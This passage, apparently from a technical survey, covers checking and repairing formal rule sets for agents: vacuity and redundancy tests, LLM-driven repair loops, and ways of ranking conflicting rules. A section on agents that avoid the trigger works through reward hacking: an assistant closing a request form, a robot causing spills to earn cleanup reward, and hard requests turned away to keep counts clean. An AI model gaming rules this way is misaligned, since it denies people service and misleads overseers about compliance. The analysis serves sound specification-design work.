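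### Vacuous requirements at Bosch

Post and colleagues looked for this defect in real requirements with time limits. They illustrate it with two requirements for a driver-assistance function:

1. If somebody presses the button for more than 5 seconds, the function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds.
2. Nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds.

The requirements are consistent, but the first can never take effect. One possible repair limits the second requirement to the time before start-up.

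They call a requirement vacuous if, given all the others, it is equivalent to a simpler one, which they get by cutting off the end of the requirement. In this example, the simpler requirement is "nobody presses the button for more than 5 seconds". Their tool builds the same kind of combined automaton as their check for real-time inconsistency, then checks for each requirement whether any run reaches the last stage before a violation. Here, the run reaches that stage when the button has been down for more than 5 seconds and the function is still off. If no run gets there, the requirement is vacuous.

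They applied the tool to ten car components with 10 to 81 requirements each. Engineers had already reviewed all 258 requirements. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, and the check of another, with only 10 requirements, ran out of memory. The only defect found was in the largest component. Under requirement 71, the car must start regeneration within a millisecond if the accelerator is at 0 and the driver brakes. Requirement 3 gives the accelerator's range as "between 0 and 100", but the formal version excluded the endpoints, so the accelerator could never be at 0 and requirement 71 never applied. A reader was unlikely to notice this because more than 60 requirements separated the two. Finding and correcting the error took about half an hour.

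Here too, the running time depended little on the number of requirements. The tool needed about three minutes for the corrected set of 81, but 26 minutes for one set of 27 and 14 seconds for another set of 27.

One vacuous requirement in 258 is far below Beer and colleagues' 20%, and the later Bosch sets that Langenfeld and colleagues analysed contained only nine in about 1,800. This may be partly because reviewers had already removed the obvious cases. The two rates also measure different things, since a rule can be vacuous in one system because of how engineers built it, whereas an inherently vacuous rule has no effect in any system that complies with the set. People formalised these requirements, so the rate for rules translated by language models could be quite different. A translator could easily repeat a mistake like the misread range wherever a handbook uses the word "between".

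### Rules that the others already imply

Deleting a redundant rule allows no new traces, because the other rules already imply it. A solver can confirm that a rule is redundant, as in N-Check, by showing that no trace violates it while satisfying all the others.

Redundancy and vacuity overlap only partly. The 3-second limit alone prevents a long press of the button, so the rule about long presses is redundant as well as vacuous. The ban on grants excludes requests only in combination with the rule that every request needs a grant. That rule is vacuous but not redundant, because deleting it would permit requests again. A developer should therefore run the redundancy test before deleting a rule whose trigger is impossible. If the rule is redundant, the other rules exclude the trigger without it. If not, the rule's own demand conflicts with the other rules, which is a vacuous conflict, and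 deleting the rule changes what the agent may do.

Henkel, Hauff and colleagues write in *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements* that a vacuous requirement always shows up as redundant too. This holds for the Bosch type of check, which tests whether a finite history can reach the trigger. If the request rule had a deadline, a history could end with a request still waiting, and the tools would then report a real-time inconsistency instead of a vacuity.

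Many redundant rules have triggers that can occur. Henkel and colleagues describe two requirements that call for the same response to the same event, one within 3 time units and the other within 5. The second is redundant because any system that meets the first also meets the second. It may still belong in the document, because a regulator demands that wording or a department wants to see its own requirement there. Such repetition is harmless as long as somebody keeps track of it. Otherwise, an editor who relaxes the limit of 3 to 10 may not realize that the other requirement still imposes a limit of 5.

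Unintended redundancy can be a sign that a requirement is missing. If an engineer copies a rule about the left lamp to create one for the right lamp and forgets to change the name, the set contains the left-lamp rule twice and no rule for the right lamp. Deleting the duplicate would still leave the right lamp without a rule. A mistranslation can also make a rule redundant. If "Grant every request as soon as possible" is translated with "eventually", it becomes redundant next to a rule that sets a two-minute limit for granting requests, although the English sentence may require more than that limit does.

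Whether a rule is redundant also depends on the other rules in the set. If two rules are identical, each makes the other redundant, so a developer who deletes every rule on the tool's list of redundant rules could lose both. The tool has to check the set again after each deletion.

Henkel and colleagues tested 22 sets of requirements, nearly all from the car industry. Ten of them are versions of the Bosch sets that Langenfeld and colleagues used. For each requirement, the tool looks for a run that breaks it and obeys all the others, with a limit of 15 minutes per requirement and 24 hours per set. These are some of the results:

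| Requirements | Redundant | Checks that timed out | Never checked | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 1 min |
| 83 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 23 min |
| 107 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 min |
| 146 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 33 min |
| 254 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 4 h 17 min |
| 407 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 h 44 min |
| 699 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 13 h 39 min |
| 763 | 55 | 29 | 242 | 24 h (stopped) |
| 763, with a limit of 5 minutes per check | 34 | 117 | 0 | 21 h 36 min |

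Most of the smaller sets fit easily into a nightly check. With the shorter time limit, the tool tried every requirement in the largest set but found 21 fewer redundancies. Proving that a requirement is redundant means ruling out every run that could break only that requirement, which presumably takes longer than finding one such run.

The share of redundant requirements ranges from none in several sets to 23% in the set of 146. Fisman and colleagues cite a real hardware block in which nine of 17 formulas were redundant. The tool does not show which other requirements make one redundant, and Henkel and colleagues report that investigating each finding still takes a lot of time. Some of the redundancies came from the formalisation, not the original text.

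### Agents that avoid the trigger

A trace without requests causes a different problem when it earns a reward. Suppose an assistant runs an office's request form and can close it. If the form stays open, 20 requests arrive in a month, and the assistant has an independent 95% chance of granting each one. At the end of the month, it receives a reward of 1 if it has obeyed the request rule throughout, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if it keeps the form open and tries to grant every request, but it always receives 1 if it closes the form.

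Rewarding the assistant for every step in which no request is waiting gives the same incentive, because it earns no reward from the time a request is made until it is granted. A planner that maximises the probability of obeying the rule would also close the form, unless another rule prevented it. These calculations are about an invented office. An agent that learns by trial and error would learn to do this only if it happened to close the form during training.

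An agent has more incentive to prevent rules from being triggered when it is rewarded for following a whole handbook, because a trace in which nothing happens can earn the full reward. The agent can't prevent every trigger, but it gains from each one it does prevent.

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to satisfy a rule by avoiding its trigger. An agent with the rule "when you spill something, clean it up" should avoid spills. But a care robot with the rule "when you see a user fall, call for support" could avoid its trigger by looking away. The two formulas have the same structure, so the logic does not distinguish good avoidance from bad. Someone has to decide for each trigger whether the agent may avoid it.

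One safeguard is to require that the trigger be reachable. A developer can apply the original vacuity test to the trained agent and its environment together, checking whether they satisfy G ¬request. Adding F request to the rule set and calling the solver would not reveal the problem, because the rules allow requests and the agent prevents them. The test on the agent and environment detects an assistant that keeps the form closed all month, but not one that waits for a single request, grants it and then closes the form. Making F request part of the reward has the same weakness, and it also penalises the assistant in a month when nobody needs anything.

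Counting how often a rule is triggered gives a better picture, because "no violations" means something different after 400 requests than after none. But it is hard to tell from the total whether an agent is avoiding just the difficult cases. Suppose 40 of the 400 requests are hard and the assistant fails half of those, granting 95% overall. If it turns the hard ones away so that they aren't counted, it grants 360 out of 360. The total drops by only 10%, which could also happen in a slow month. Counting hard requests separately would show them falling from 40 to zero.

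### Paying for each fulfilled trigger

The designer could also reward the assistant only when it grants a request. A reward machine can do this by giving 1 on the move from "waiting" to "clear" and 0 everywhere else, with an extra 1 for a request that the assistant grants immediately. The assistant no longer gets a reward for closing the form.

But the assistant now gains from every request, including those it files itself. Similarly, suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for each spill it removes. If people spill something every 20 steps, a robot that only cleans up after them earns 5 in 100 steps, while one that alternates between spilling and cleaning earns 50. The second robot always obeys "clean up every spill", and neither the vacuity test nor a count of triggers would detect the problem, because its own spills make the rule apply more often.

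Charging the agent for each trigger reduces this incentive. If a spill costs 1 and cleaning it up earns 1, making a spill on purpose gains nothing, and the robot still has a reason to clean up once the spill is there. This balance holds only if the robot always succeeds. When the chance of success varies, a single charge is too low for some triggers and too high for others. With a charge of 0.9 and a payment of 1, the two kinds of request from the office would work out like this:

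| Request | Chance of granting it | Average gain per request | What the assistant gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 100% | +0.1 | causing more of them |
| hard | 50% | −0.4 | preventing them |

The designer could penalize each kind of request separately, by an amount equal to its chance of success. But that chance changes as the agent learns, and the incentive returns for any kind of request the designer overlooks.

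Another option is to reward the agent only for triggers it did not cause. The labelling function would then need one proposition for requests from users and another for requests from the assistant. These requests are easy to tell apart if users have to log in, but it is harder to determine whether a robot caused a spill by leaving a cup where somebody was bound to knock it over.

If possible, the designer should prevent the agent from affecting the trigger. An assistant that can neither close the form nor submit requests has far fewer ways to change how many requests arrive, so the designer can reward it for each grant. This isn't possible for a cleaning robot, because it has to move among the things it could spill.

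## Repairing a conflicting rule set

The office rules "grant every request at once" and "grant nothing while the alarm is ringing" fail a realizability check. The failure doesn't show whether the office really requires both, the translator dropped an exception from one of the sentences, or requests never arrive while the alarm is ringing. Each cause calls for a different repair, so somebody has to find the cause before changing a formula.

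### Where the conflict comes from

If the source text is at fault, each formula matches its sentence, but the sentences contradict each other. If the translation is at fault, at least one formula differs from its sentence. If an assumption is missing, every formula matches its sentence, but the rules are required to hold even in a situation that can't happen. An unsatisfiable core reduces the number of rules to read but doesn't identify the cause. Andresel and colleagues warn that a conflict flagged by LTLGuard may mean inconsistent requirements or an inaccurate formalisation.

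Translating a formula back into English can expose a translation error to people who don't read logic. In an example from *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a user asks for a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The system produces a formula with "eventually", which translates back to the blind being closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The user objects, and the system replaces "eventually" with "always". In another example, ten rounds of such feedback don't produce a formula the user accepts.

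Some sentences have no single correct translation. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and a solver found that the five versions were not all equivalent for 12 of the requirements. For example, two requirements set air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200 mL/min. The model then reworded all 12 until its translations agreed. Agreement shows that the new wording is clear, but the model may have chosen a reading that the requirement's writers did not intend, so the user still has to review it.

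A missing assumption is harder to spot, because there is no sentence to compare with a formula. It helps to ask somebody who knows the building whether the history that leads to the conflict could happen.

### Ways to change the rules

For the two office rules, a developer has at least these options:

| Repair | New formula or assumption | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| translate again | G(request → F granted), if the English only said "in due course" | the handbook stays as it is |
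| weaken a deadline | G(request → F granted), although the English said "at once" | somebody has to change the handbook, and people may wait until the alarm stops |
| add an exception | G((request ∧ ¬alarm) → granted) | the agent refuses requests during an alarm |
| add an assumption | G ¬(request ∧ alarm), to the left of the arrow | if the two ever coincide, neither rule binds the agent on that trace |
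| delete a rule | only G(alarm → ¬granted) remains | the agent may ignore every request |

Retranslating the rule and weakening its deadline give the same formula here, but retranslating corrects a mistake, while weakening the deadline changes office policy. If a developer records only the new formula, the record won't show which of the two was done. Either repair works only if every alarm eventually stops.

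Adding an exception to a rule usually changes the rule set less than deleting the rule. With three propositions, each step has eight possible combinations of truth values, and the two office rules permit four of them. Adding the exception permits a fifth, in which a request is refused during an alarm. Deleting either rule permits six in total.

The solver would also accept the exception in the alarm rule. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example in which the choice matters more. One rule tells a care robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a user's fall, and another forbids the call when the emergency level is low. An exception in either rule removes the conflict, but the robot calls for help after a fall that looks minor only if the exception is in the second rule. Developers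 can also leave both rules unchanged and rank them.

Deleting a rule can be risky even if the solver finds it redundant. Hall and Eiers found that one dialysis requirement was redundant. It says to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if venous pressure falls below its lower limit, but another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so in the logic the alarm never has to sound. On a real machine the pressure may still fall below the limit, and the patient would then need the alarm.

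### Keeping as many rules as possible

If a rule set is unsatisfiable, a solver can help choose which rules to drop. In maximum satisfiability, each rule f has a weight w(f), and the solver searches for a satisfiable subset I of the rules with the largest total weight. If every weight is 1, this means keeping as many rules as possible. The developer can also mark some rules as "hard", which the solver may not drop. The two office rules are satisfiable together, so the solver would keep both unless the developer added a hard scenario such as F(request ∧ alarm).

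*Consistency Analysis of AUTOSAR Timing Requirements* (Beringer and Wehrheim, 2020) applies this method to timing rules for car software. In its example, a program called Logic controls when the indicator lights come on. Logic must wait for a pre-processing program to end and must finish within 4 milliseconds of the start of pre-processing, but it takes at least 10 milliseconds to run. The analysis software turns all the timing rules into 11 inequalities, and the solver drops the 4-millisecond limit and keeps the other ten.

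That looks sensible, but the solver could have kept ten inequalities in three other ways:

| Inequality dropped | What the remaining ten permit |
|---|---|
| Logic finishes within 4 ms of the start of pre-processing | a slow response |
| Logic takes at least 10 ms | a faster program than the engineers may have |
| pre-processing ends before Logic starts | Logic running before its input is ready |
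| pre-processing starts before it ends | a program that ends before it starts |

All four solutions have the same score, although the last is absurd. Marking the inequality as hard would exclude that solution. Beringer and Wehrheim give every inequality the same weight and note that the solution is not unique. They treat the solution as a hint for an engineer, who revises the requirements and runs the check again.

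Keeping as many rules as possible also favours rules that a handbook repeats. Suppose that "grant every request at once" appears in two chapters and the alarm rule in one. In the scenario where a request arrives during an alarm, the largest consistent set contains both copies of the request rule and omits the alarm rule. Splitting one long rule into several short ones can have the same effect. Weights could correct this, but somebody would have to decide how important each rule is.

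Finding a largest consistent subset can also take much longer than checking consistency. Beringer and Wehrheim tested the consistency of sets of 100 randomly generated timing rules in less than 0.6 seconds. When a set was inconsistent, finding a largest consistent subset took between 1.3 and 339 seconds, depending on the type of rule. These rules are simple inequalities, and LTL formulas are generally harder to solve.

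### AutoSafeLTL: rewriting an instruction until it passes

A solver can pass its findings to a language model instead of proposing a repair itself, and the model does better when the findings are detailed. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do, and let it correct rejected answers up to five times. Accuracy reached 58.5% when they told the model only that its answer was wrong, 80.0% when they also told it which requirements the answer violated, and 98.5% when they added a concrete counterexample. The solver checked the answers against the same formulas that produced the feedback, so these figures don't show whether the formulas were correct.

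Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, use such a loop to make new instructions comply with fixed safety rules. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, may rewrite the instruction but not the rules. It requires language inclusion, which means that every trace that satisfies the instruction's formula φ must also satisfy each safety rule ψ. Equivalently, no trace may satisfy φ ∧ ¬ψ. The loop works like this:

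1. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, translates a driving instruction into LTL.
2. GPT-4 replaces the formula's propositions with the closest ones from the safety rules.
3. Ordinary software checks the syntax, turns the formulas into automata and searches for a trace that φ permits and a safety rule forbids.
4. If the software finds one, GPT-4 explains the violation, the small model rewrites the formula, and the checks start again.

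On 300 navigation tasks, 98% of the small model's first formulas and all of GPT-4's formulas failed the inclusion check. After the loop, none failed. The loop took 4.3 rounds on average according to the results table, though the text gives 5.7 in one place. It took 15.0 rounds without the step that matches propositions and 11.0 without the explanations.

The figure is 0% because AutoSafeLTL outputs only formulas that pass. It also stops after a maximum number of rounds, and Li and colleagues don't report how often it reached that limit.

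Inclusion is much stricter than consistency, so the high initial failure rates don't show that the instructions were dangerous. "Deliver the parcel" (F delivered) is compatible with "never speed" (G ¬speeding), but it fails the inclusion check because a trace in which the driver speeds and delivers the parcel satisfies it. An instruction that just doesn't mention speeding therefore counts as a violation. Joining the two formulas with "and" produces one that always passes, without a language model. Rewriting is necessary only if the joined formula is unsatisfiable or the agent can't carry it out. An inclusion check also accepts a contradictory instruction, because no trace satisfies it and so none can break a safety rule. Li and colleagues describe no separate test for contradictory instructions.

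Their worked example shows how a repair can empty an instruction. A driver wants to go straight for 200 metres, then turn right, and the first formula contains F straight_200m. After three rounds of repair, the corresponding part is:

G(location_start → (F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m))

Once the trip starts, the car must either drive the 200 metres at some point or never do so. Every trace satisfies this condition, so it restricts nothing, although Li and colleagues describe it as adding a restriction. They do state that their framework prioritizes complying with the safety rules over following the instruction exactly.

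The final formula doesn't seem to guarantee compliance either. The safety constraint in the example includes G(straight_1km → arrive_destination), but the final formula contains neither proposition. A trace can therefore satisfy the formula and violate the constraint, and a correct inclusion check should have found such a trace. Unless the example contains a misprint, the check that produced the 0% figure is weaker than its definition.

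Li and colleagues also measured fidelity on 1,000 tasks by checking whether the formulas kept waypoints and actions intact. The score fell from 94.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 91.1% after the last, which trained the model on safety repairs. This check may miss losses like the one in the example, because the formula there still contains "straight_200m".

### Revising an encoding until the verdict is right

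Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, apply a similar loop to financial law, with the difference that the solver's answer has to match a decision made by people. They used 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had penalised a firm. A language model translates the relevant statutes and the facts of the case into constraints without temporal operators. The solver then runs two tests:

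- The statutes alone must be satisfiable.
- The statutes, the facts and the statement "there is no penalty" must be unsatisfiable together, since the regulator did impose one.

If the solver gives the wrong answer to either, the model revises its encoding until the answer is right. Reviewers judged 86.2% of the encodings correct before any revision. The cases are small, with 31 constraints on average and at most 63.

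Reproducing a known verdict is better evidence that an encoding is correct than consistency alone, but many wrong encodings can also do so. In one case, an insurer's capital was about 111% of its risk capital, below the 200% minimum for the top category, and the insurer had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. An encoding that penalised every firm with an unexecuted plan, however much capital it had, would be consistent and still give the correct verdict. A case in which the regulator did not penalise the firm could expose this error, but all 87 cases ended in a penalty.

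The system then uses maximum satisfiability to find what the firm should have done differently. The statutes are hard constraints and the facts are soft ones, so the solver changes as few facts as possible and leaves the rules as they are. For the insurer, it suggests one change, carrying out the plan. But the printed rules also require a firm with this little capital to remove a person and obtain approval for its assets. The listed facts mention neither step, and the solver can give unstated facts any value. It can therefore treat both steps as done, so following the suggestion might not be enough.

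Hsia and colleagues report 100% accuracy for this step, compared with 33% for a language model without a solver. They measured accuracy against the solver's own output, so the 100% figure does not show whether the encodings reflect the law.

### Comparing the rule before and after

As the 200-metre example shows, a model in one of these loops can satisfy the solver by changing what a rule means. Hall and Eiers tested how many such changes a consistency check would detect. They wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 dialysis requirements and substituted them one at a time. One requirement is that the machine disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid is colder than 33°C, and its faulty version requires the opposite. All 64 altered sets were still satisfiable, so the check detected none of the faults.

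A solver can compare a new formula with the old one in both directions. It looks for traces that satisfy old ∧ ¬new, which only the new formula forbids, and traces that satisfy new ∧ ¬old, which only the new formula permits. Comparing each faulty formula with the original in this way caught 63 of the 64 faults. Danso and colleagues used the same test to grade LTL translations.

The exception in the office's request rule forbids nothing new, and the only new behaviour it allows is refusing a request during an alarm. The developer intended this, so a reviewer can approve the repair. For the driving instruction, the solver could return a trip in which the car never drives the 200 metres, which would show the reviewer that the instruction no longer had any effect.

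The traces permitted before and after a repair have to be compared rule by rule. An unsatisfiable rule set permits no traces, so if the old set was unsatisfiable, comparing the whole sets would uselessly report every trace the new set permits as newly permitted. The vocabulary also has to be detailed enough to express the differences between the rules. The one fault that Hall and Eiers missed changed nothing that their propositions and variables could express. Their formulas describe only the current state of the machine, so they didn't test mistakes such as writing "eventually" for "always".

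If the old formula was a mistranslation, a good repair has to differ from it, so the reviewer needs the original English sentence as well as the two formulas. Translating a formula into English and back can't replace that review. Hall and Eiers also did this with their 64 formulas, and every result was equivalent to the original formula, but a wrong formula can pass this test too. For example, if a translator turns a ban on grants into G ¬request, the English version will be "nobody makes a request", which translates back to G ¬request.

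Repairs can also break correct rules. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa et al., 2026) measured this for logic problems, constraint models and planning tasks, but not for LTL. When a language model criticised and rewrote its own specifications, 11.8% of the correct ones became wrong. The paper's system, DRAGO, replaces the model's criticism with fixed checks, such as whether the specification declares as many objects as the text mentions. It keeps a rewrite only if the rewrite does better on these checks, and it rejects some rewrites that loosen the constraints. With DRAGO, 1.3% of the correct specifications became wrong.

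Test cases are another safeguard. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), language models were given the steps of a real system that their specifications had got wrong, and they repaired the specifications. The repaired specifications also passed on steps that the models had not been given. For a handbook, people could list situations with the right outcome for each, including some in which the agent should do nothing, and withhold part of the list from the model to test its repairs. An insurer with ample capital and an unexecuted plan would be a good test case for the financial rules.

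### Experts repairing rules with a model's help

Kleijwegt and colleagues leave the repair to people. Their tool, SLEEC-LLM, starts from a model checker's counterexample, which for the care robot's rules about falls is a bare list of events, measurements and clock ticks. A language model then explains in English which rules conflict and when, and suggests two repairs, which can involve adding, combining, removing or modifying a rule.

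In a trial, two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each repaired a set of four rules with the model's help, then swapped sets and worked without it. The rules contained deliberate conflicts, and each session lasted at most 25 minutes.

| Rule set | Help from the model | Time | Conflicts resolved | Submissions to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, home assistance | no | 25 min (time ran out) | 2 of 4 | 6 |
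| ASPEN, forest monitoring | no | 25 min (time ran out) | 2 of 4 | 8 |
| ALMI, home assistance | yes | 12.5 min | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| ASPEN, forest monitoring | yes | 25 min | 4 of 4 | 6 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the tool reduced both time and submissions by 63%, measured per resolved conflict. Without the model, the groups resolved four conflicts in 50 minutes, or one every 12.5 minutes. With it, they resolved eight in 37.5 minutes, or one every 4.7 minutes. Total time fell by only 25%, and total submissions fell from 14 to 10, but these totals understate the benefit because the manual sessions ended with half the conflicts unresolved.

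With just two sessions per condition and no stated number of participants, a difference between the groups could explain much of the result. Both groups also used the model first, which could have biased the comparison in either direction, since practice may have helped them in the later manual session or tiredness may have slowed them. Participants found the explanations helpful but ran into syntax errors in the suggested rules.

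Kleijwegt and colleagues counted a conflict as resolved once the rules no longer clashed. Deleting either of the robot's two rules about falls would have met that standard. The researchers don't report whether anybody compared the repaired rules with what the experts had wanted the robot to do.

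## Deciding which rule gives way

Some conflicts remain after every repair because the office does want every request granted immediately and nothing granted while the alarm is ringing. Someone then has to decide which rule gives way, and the decision must be in a form the agent can apply.

### Why a conflict can make everything obligatory

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, has the symbol for "ought" that LTL lacks. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, writes O p for "p is obligatory". Under one of its axioms, p and ¬p are never both obligatory, so it can't describe a direct conflict at all. Deleting that axiom is not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, because the remaining principles still allow this argument:

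1. A request arrives during an alarm, so O granted and O ¬granted.
2. If two things are obligatory, both together are obligatory, so O(granted ∧ ¬granted).
3. A contradiction implies every statement, including "the office burns its files".
4. Whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the office ought to burn its files.

Philosophers call this deontic explosion. They can block it by giving up the principle behind step 2, 3 or 4, but the weaker logics lose harmless conclusions too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you have promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. You also ought to visit Tom, and to give him a letter if you do. The letter has nothing to do with Jones, yet none of the three weaker logics lets you conclude that you ought to deliver it. Newer systems called adaptive logics suspend a principle only for the obligations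 that conflict, so you can still conclude that you ought to deliver the letter, but they don't settle whether you ought to meet Jones.

Plain LTL has a similar problem. If a developer adds to the two office rules a statement that a request occurs during an alarm, no trace obeys the resulting set. To check whether the rules require the office to burn its files, a solver looks for a trace that obeys the rules and in which the files survive. It finds none, so the rules count as requiring the office to burn them. For the same reason, the rules also count as requiring the files to survive.

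People don't usually treat conflicting duties as equal. If you have promised to meet somebody for lunch and your child starts choking, the duty to get the child to hospital overrides the promise. Standard deontic logic cannot express that priority, and neither can a list of LTL formulas joined by "and".

### One conflict, three rankings

Suppose the office decides that the alarm rule wins. Let v(alarm) be 1 if the agent breaks the alarm rule and 0 if it doesn't, and define v(request) in the same way. The office can then record its decision in three ways:

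| Method | Formula | Request during an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| written exception | G((request ∧ ¬alarm) → granted) | refusing breaks no rule |
| strict order | compare v(alarm) first, and v(request) only if there is a tie | refusing gives (0, 1) and granting gives (1, 0), so refusing is better |
| numerical weights | minimise 200 × v(alarm) + 1 × v(request) | refusing costs 1 and granting costs 200 |

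The agent refuses the request under all three methods. With the exception, the refusal counts as full compliance, while the other two methods still record a broken rule. An office that counts violations to find out how many people it turned away would get zero if it had used the exception.

Software can keep exceptions visible by storing them separately from the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey on automated driving, describes a framework with base rules and layers of exceptions. The base rule might be "do not cross a solid line", with an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle. If the car crosses the line under that exception, the software can log both the violation and the exception that justified it.

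### Exceptions and defeasible rules

A written exception is precise, and every LTL tool can process it. SLEEC rules express it with the keyword "unless". However, the exception in one rule repeats the condition of another. If the office later decides that drills don't count as alarms and changes the alarm rule to G((alarm ∧ ¬drill) → ¬granted), the request rule still makes an exception for every alarm. The agent may now refuse requests during a drill, although nothing forbids granting them. Somebody has to update the request rule and every other rule that makes an exception for alarms.

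A larger handbook can need many more exceptions. If every pair of rules in a handbook of 100 could conflict, the lowest-ranked rule would need up to 99 exceptions and the whole handbook up to 4,950. Some exceptions would also be long. When a conflict depends on timing, as with the rules about events A, B and C, the exception has to describe all the histories that lead to the conflict.

Defeasible deontic logic leaves the rules alone and records the priorities next to them. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe its two components: rules that hold by default, and a superiority relation that states which of two conflicting rules prevails. The office would write:

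- r₁: request ⇒ O granted
- r₂: alarm ⇒ O ¬granted
- r₂ > r₁

To prove a conclusion, the reasoner needs a supporting rule whose premises hold. It must also show, for every rule supporting the opposite conclusion, either that the rule's premises don't hold or that an applicable rule outranks it. During an alarm, r₂ supports refusing the request. The only rule against this is r₁, which r₂ outranks, so refusing is obligatory. If the office adds "¬drill" to the premises of r₂, then r₂ no longer applies during a drill, and r₁ takes effect again without anybody editing it.

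If the office leaves out the third line, the reasoner can prove neither O granted nor O ¬granted during an alarm, because each rule blocks the other. The conflict doesn't spread to the office's files, but the agent gets no instruction about the request.

A translator therefore has to supply the priorities as well as the rules. Horner and colleagues tested language models on part of an Australian consumer code for telecoms companies. Under one clause, a company must not close a complaint unless the customer consents or the company has followed one of several other clauses. One model wrote a permission for each of these cases, plus a ban that applies when none of them holds. Horner and colleagues consider the ban's long list of conditions unnecessary. They prefer a simple ban on closing complaints, because the permissions already provide the exceptions.

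The shorter version works only if the permissions outrank the ban. Without a superiority pair, the reasoner could not prove that the company may close a complaint when the customer has consented. The models are not told to write such pairs, and none of the six grading questions covers them. The long version needs no priorities because its conditions already prevent the ban and the permissions from applying to the same case. A set of translated rules could therefore score well in this test and still leave the agent without an answer wherever two rules conflict.

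### Strict orders and rulebooks

With a strict order, the developer ranks the rules once and applies that ranking to every conflict. The highest-ranked rule on which two options differ determines the choice. This method is also called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for it. Let sᵢ be 1 if a trajectory satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise, with rule 1 the most important of N rules. The trajectory's rank is

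2ᴺ − (2ᴺ⁻¹s₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²s₂ + … + s_N)

and a lower number is better. For the office, with the alarm rule first, refusing the request has rank 4 − 2 = 2 and granting it has rank 4 − 1 = 3. Rank 1 would require obeying both rules.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues let the developer leave some pairs of rules unranked. They developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, such as the number of seconds a car spends above the speed limit. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the developer ranks all the rules, this ordering of outcomes is lexicographic.

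In one of their examples, a car can hit an obstacle or cross a double solid line. The rule against collisions outranks the rule about the line, so the car crosses. In another, a stationary obstacle blocks part of the lane, and the car can choose from four paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
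| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between, unranked relative to each other. Paths b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d. But b and c are incomparable, because each breaks one of the two unranked rules. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best path, and the opposite ranking makes it c. Censi and colleagues see leaving some rules unranked as an advantage, since a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers.

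A strict order can also lead to choices that its designers might not want. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because this gives it more distance to brake and lowers the expected impact speed. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding others, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving against the traffic. The expected impact is faster, but under this strict order no reduction in speed can outweigh being at fault.

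In a strict order, a rule matters only if the options tie on every rule above it. Suppose a choice between two options involves 100 ranked rules, and the options have an independent 50% chance of differing on each rule. The first ten rules would then decide 99.9% of choices, leaving 0.1% for the other 90. The lower rules matter more if most rules don't concern the choice at hand. If the chance of differing on each rule is only 1%, the lowest rule still decides about 0.4% of choices, compared with 1% for the highest.

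Ties become much rarer when violations are measured by degree. If one route exceeds the speed limit for 10.0 seconds and another for 10.1, the car has to take the first, even if doing so breaks every rule ranked below the speed limit. A developer can avoid this by treating small differences as ties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a learning agent by Neufeld that keeps separate estimates of each action's expected reward and expected number of violations, and compares actions lexicographically with a threshold of this kind. However, a plain count of violations doesn't determine which of two conflicting rules should give way, since breaking either adds one to the total.

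Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others in a rulebook preserves every existing strict preference between outcomes. A new safety rule usually belongs near the top, where it can reverse earlier choices, so the developer has to test the old cases again. In 2019, nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rare rules such as not scaring farm animals.

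### Paying to suspend a rule

Weights allow compromises that a strict order excludes. Kasenberg and Scheutz use them for the vacuum-cleaning robot, whose method for maximising the probability of compliance breaks down when it can't obey all its rules at once. Their solution lets the robot suspend rules temporarily and pay for it. It has four rules:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
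| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

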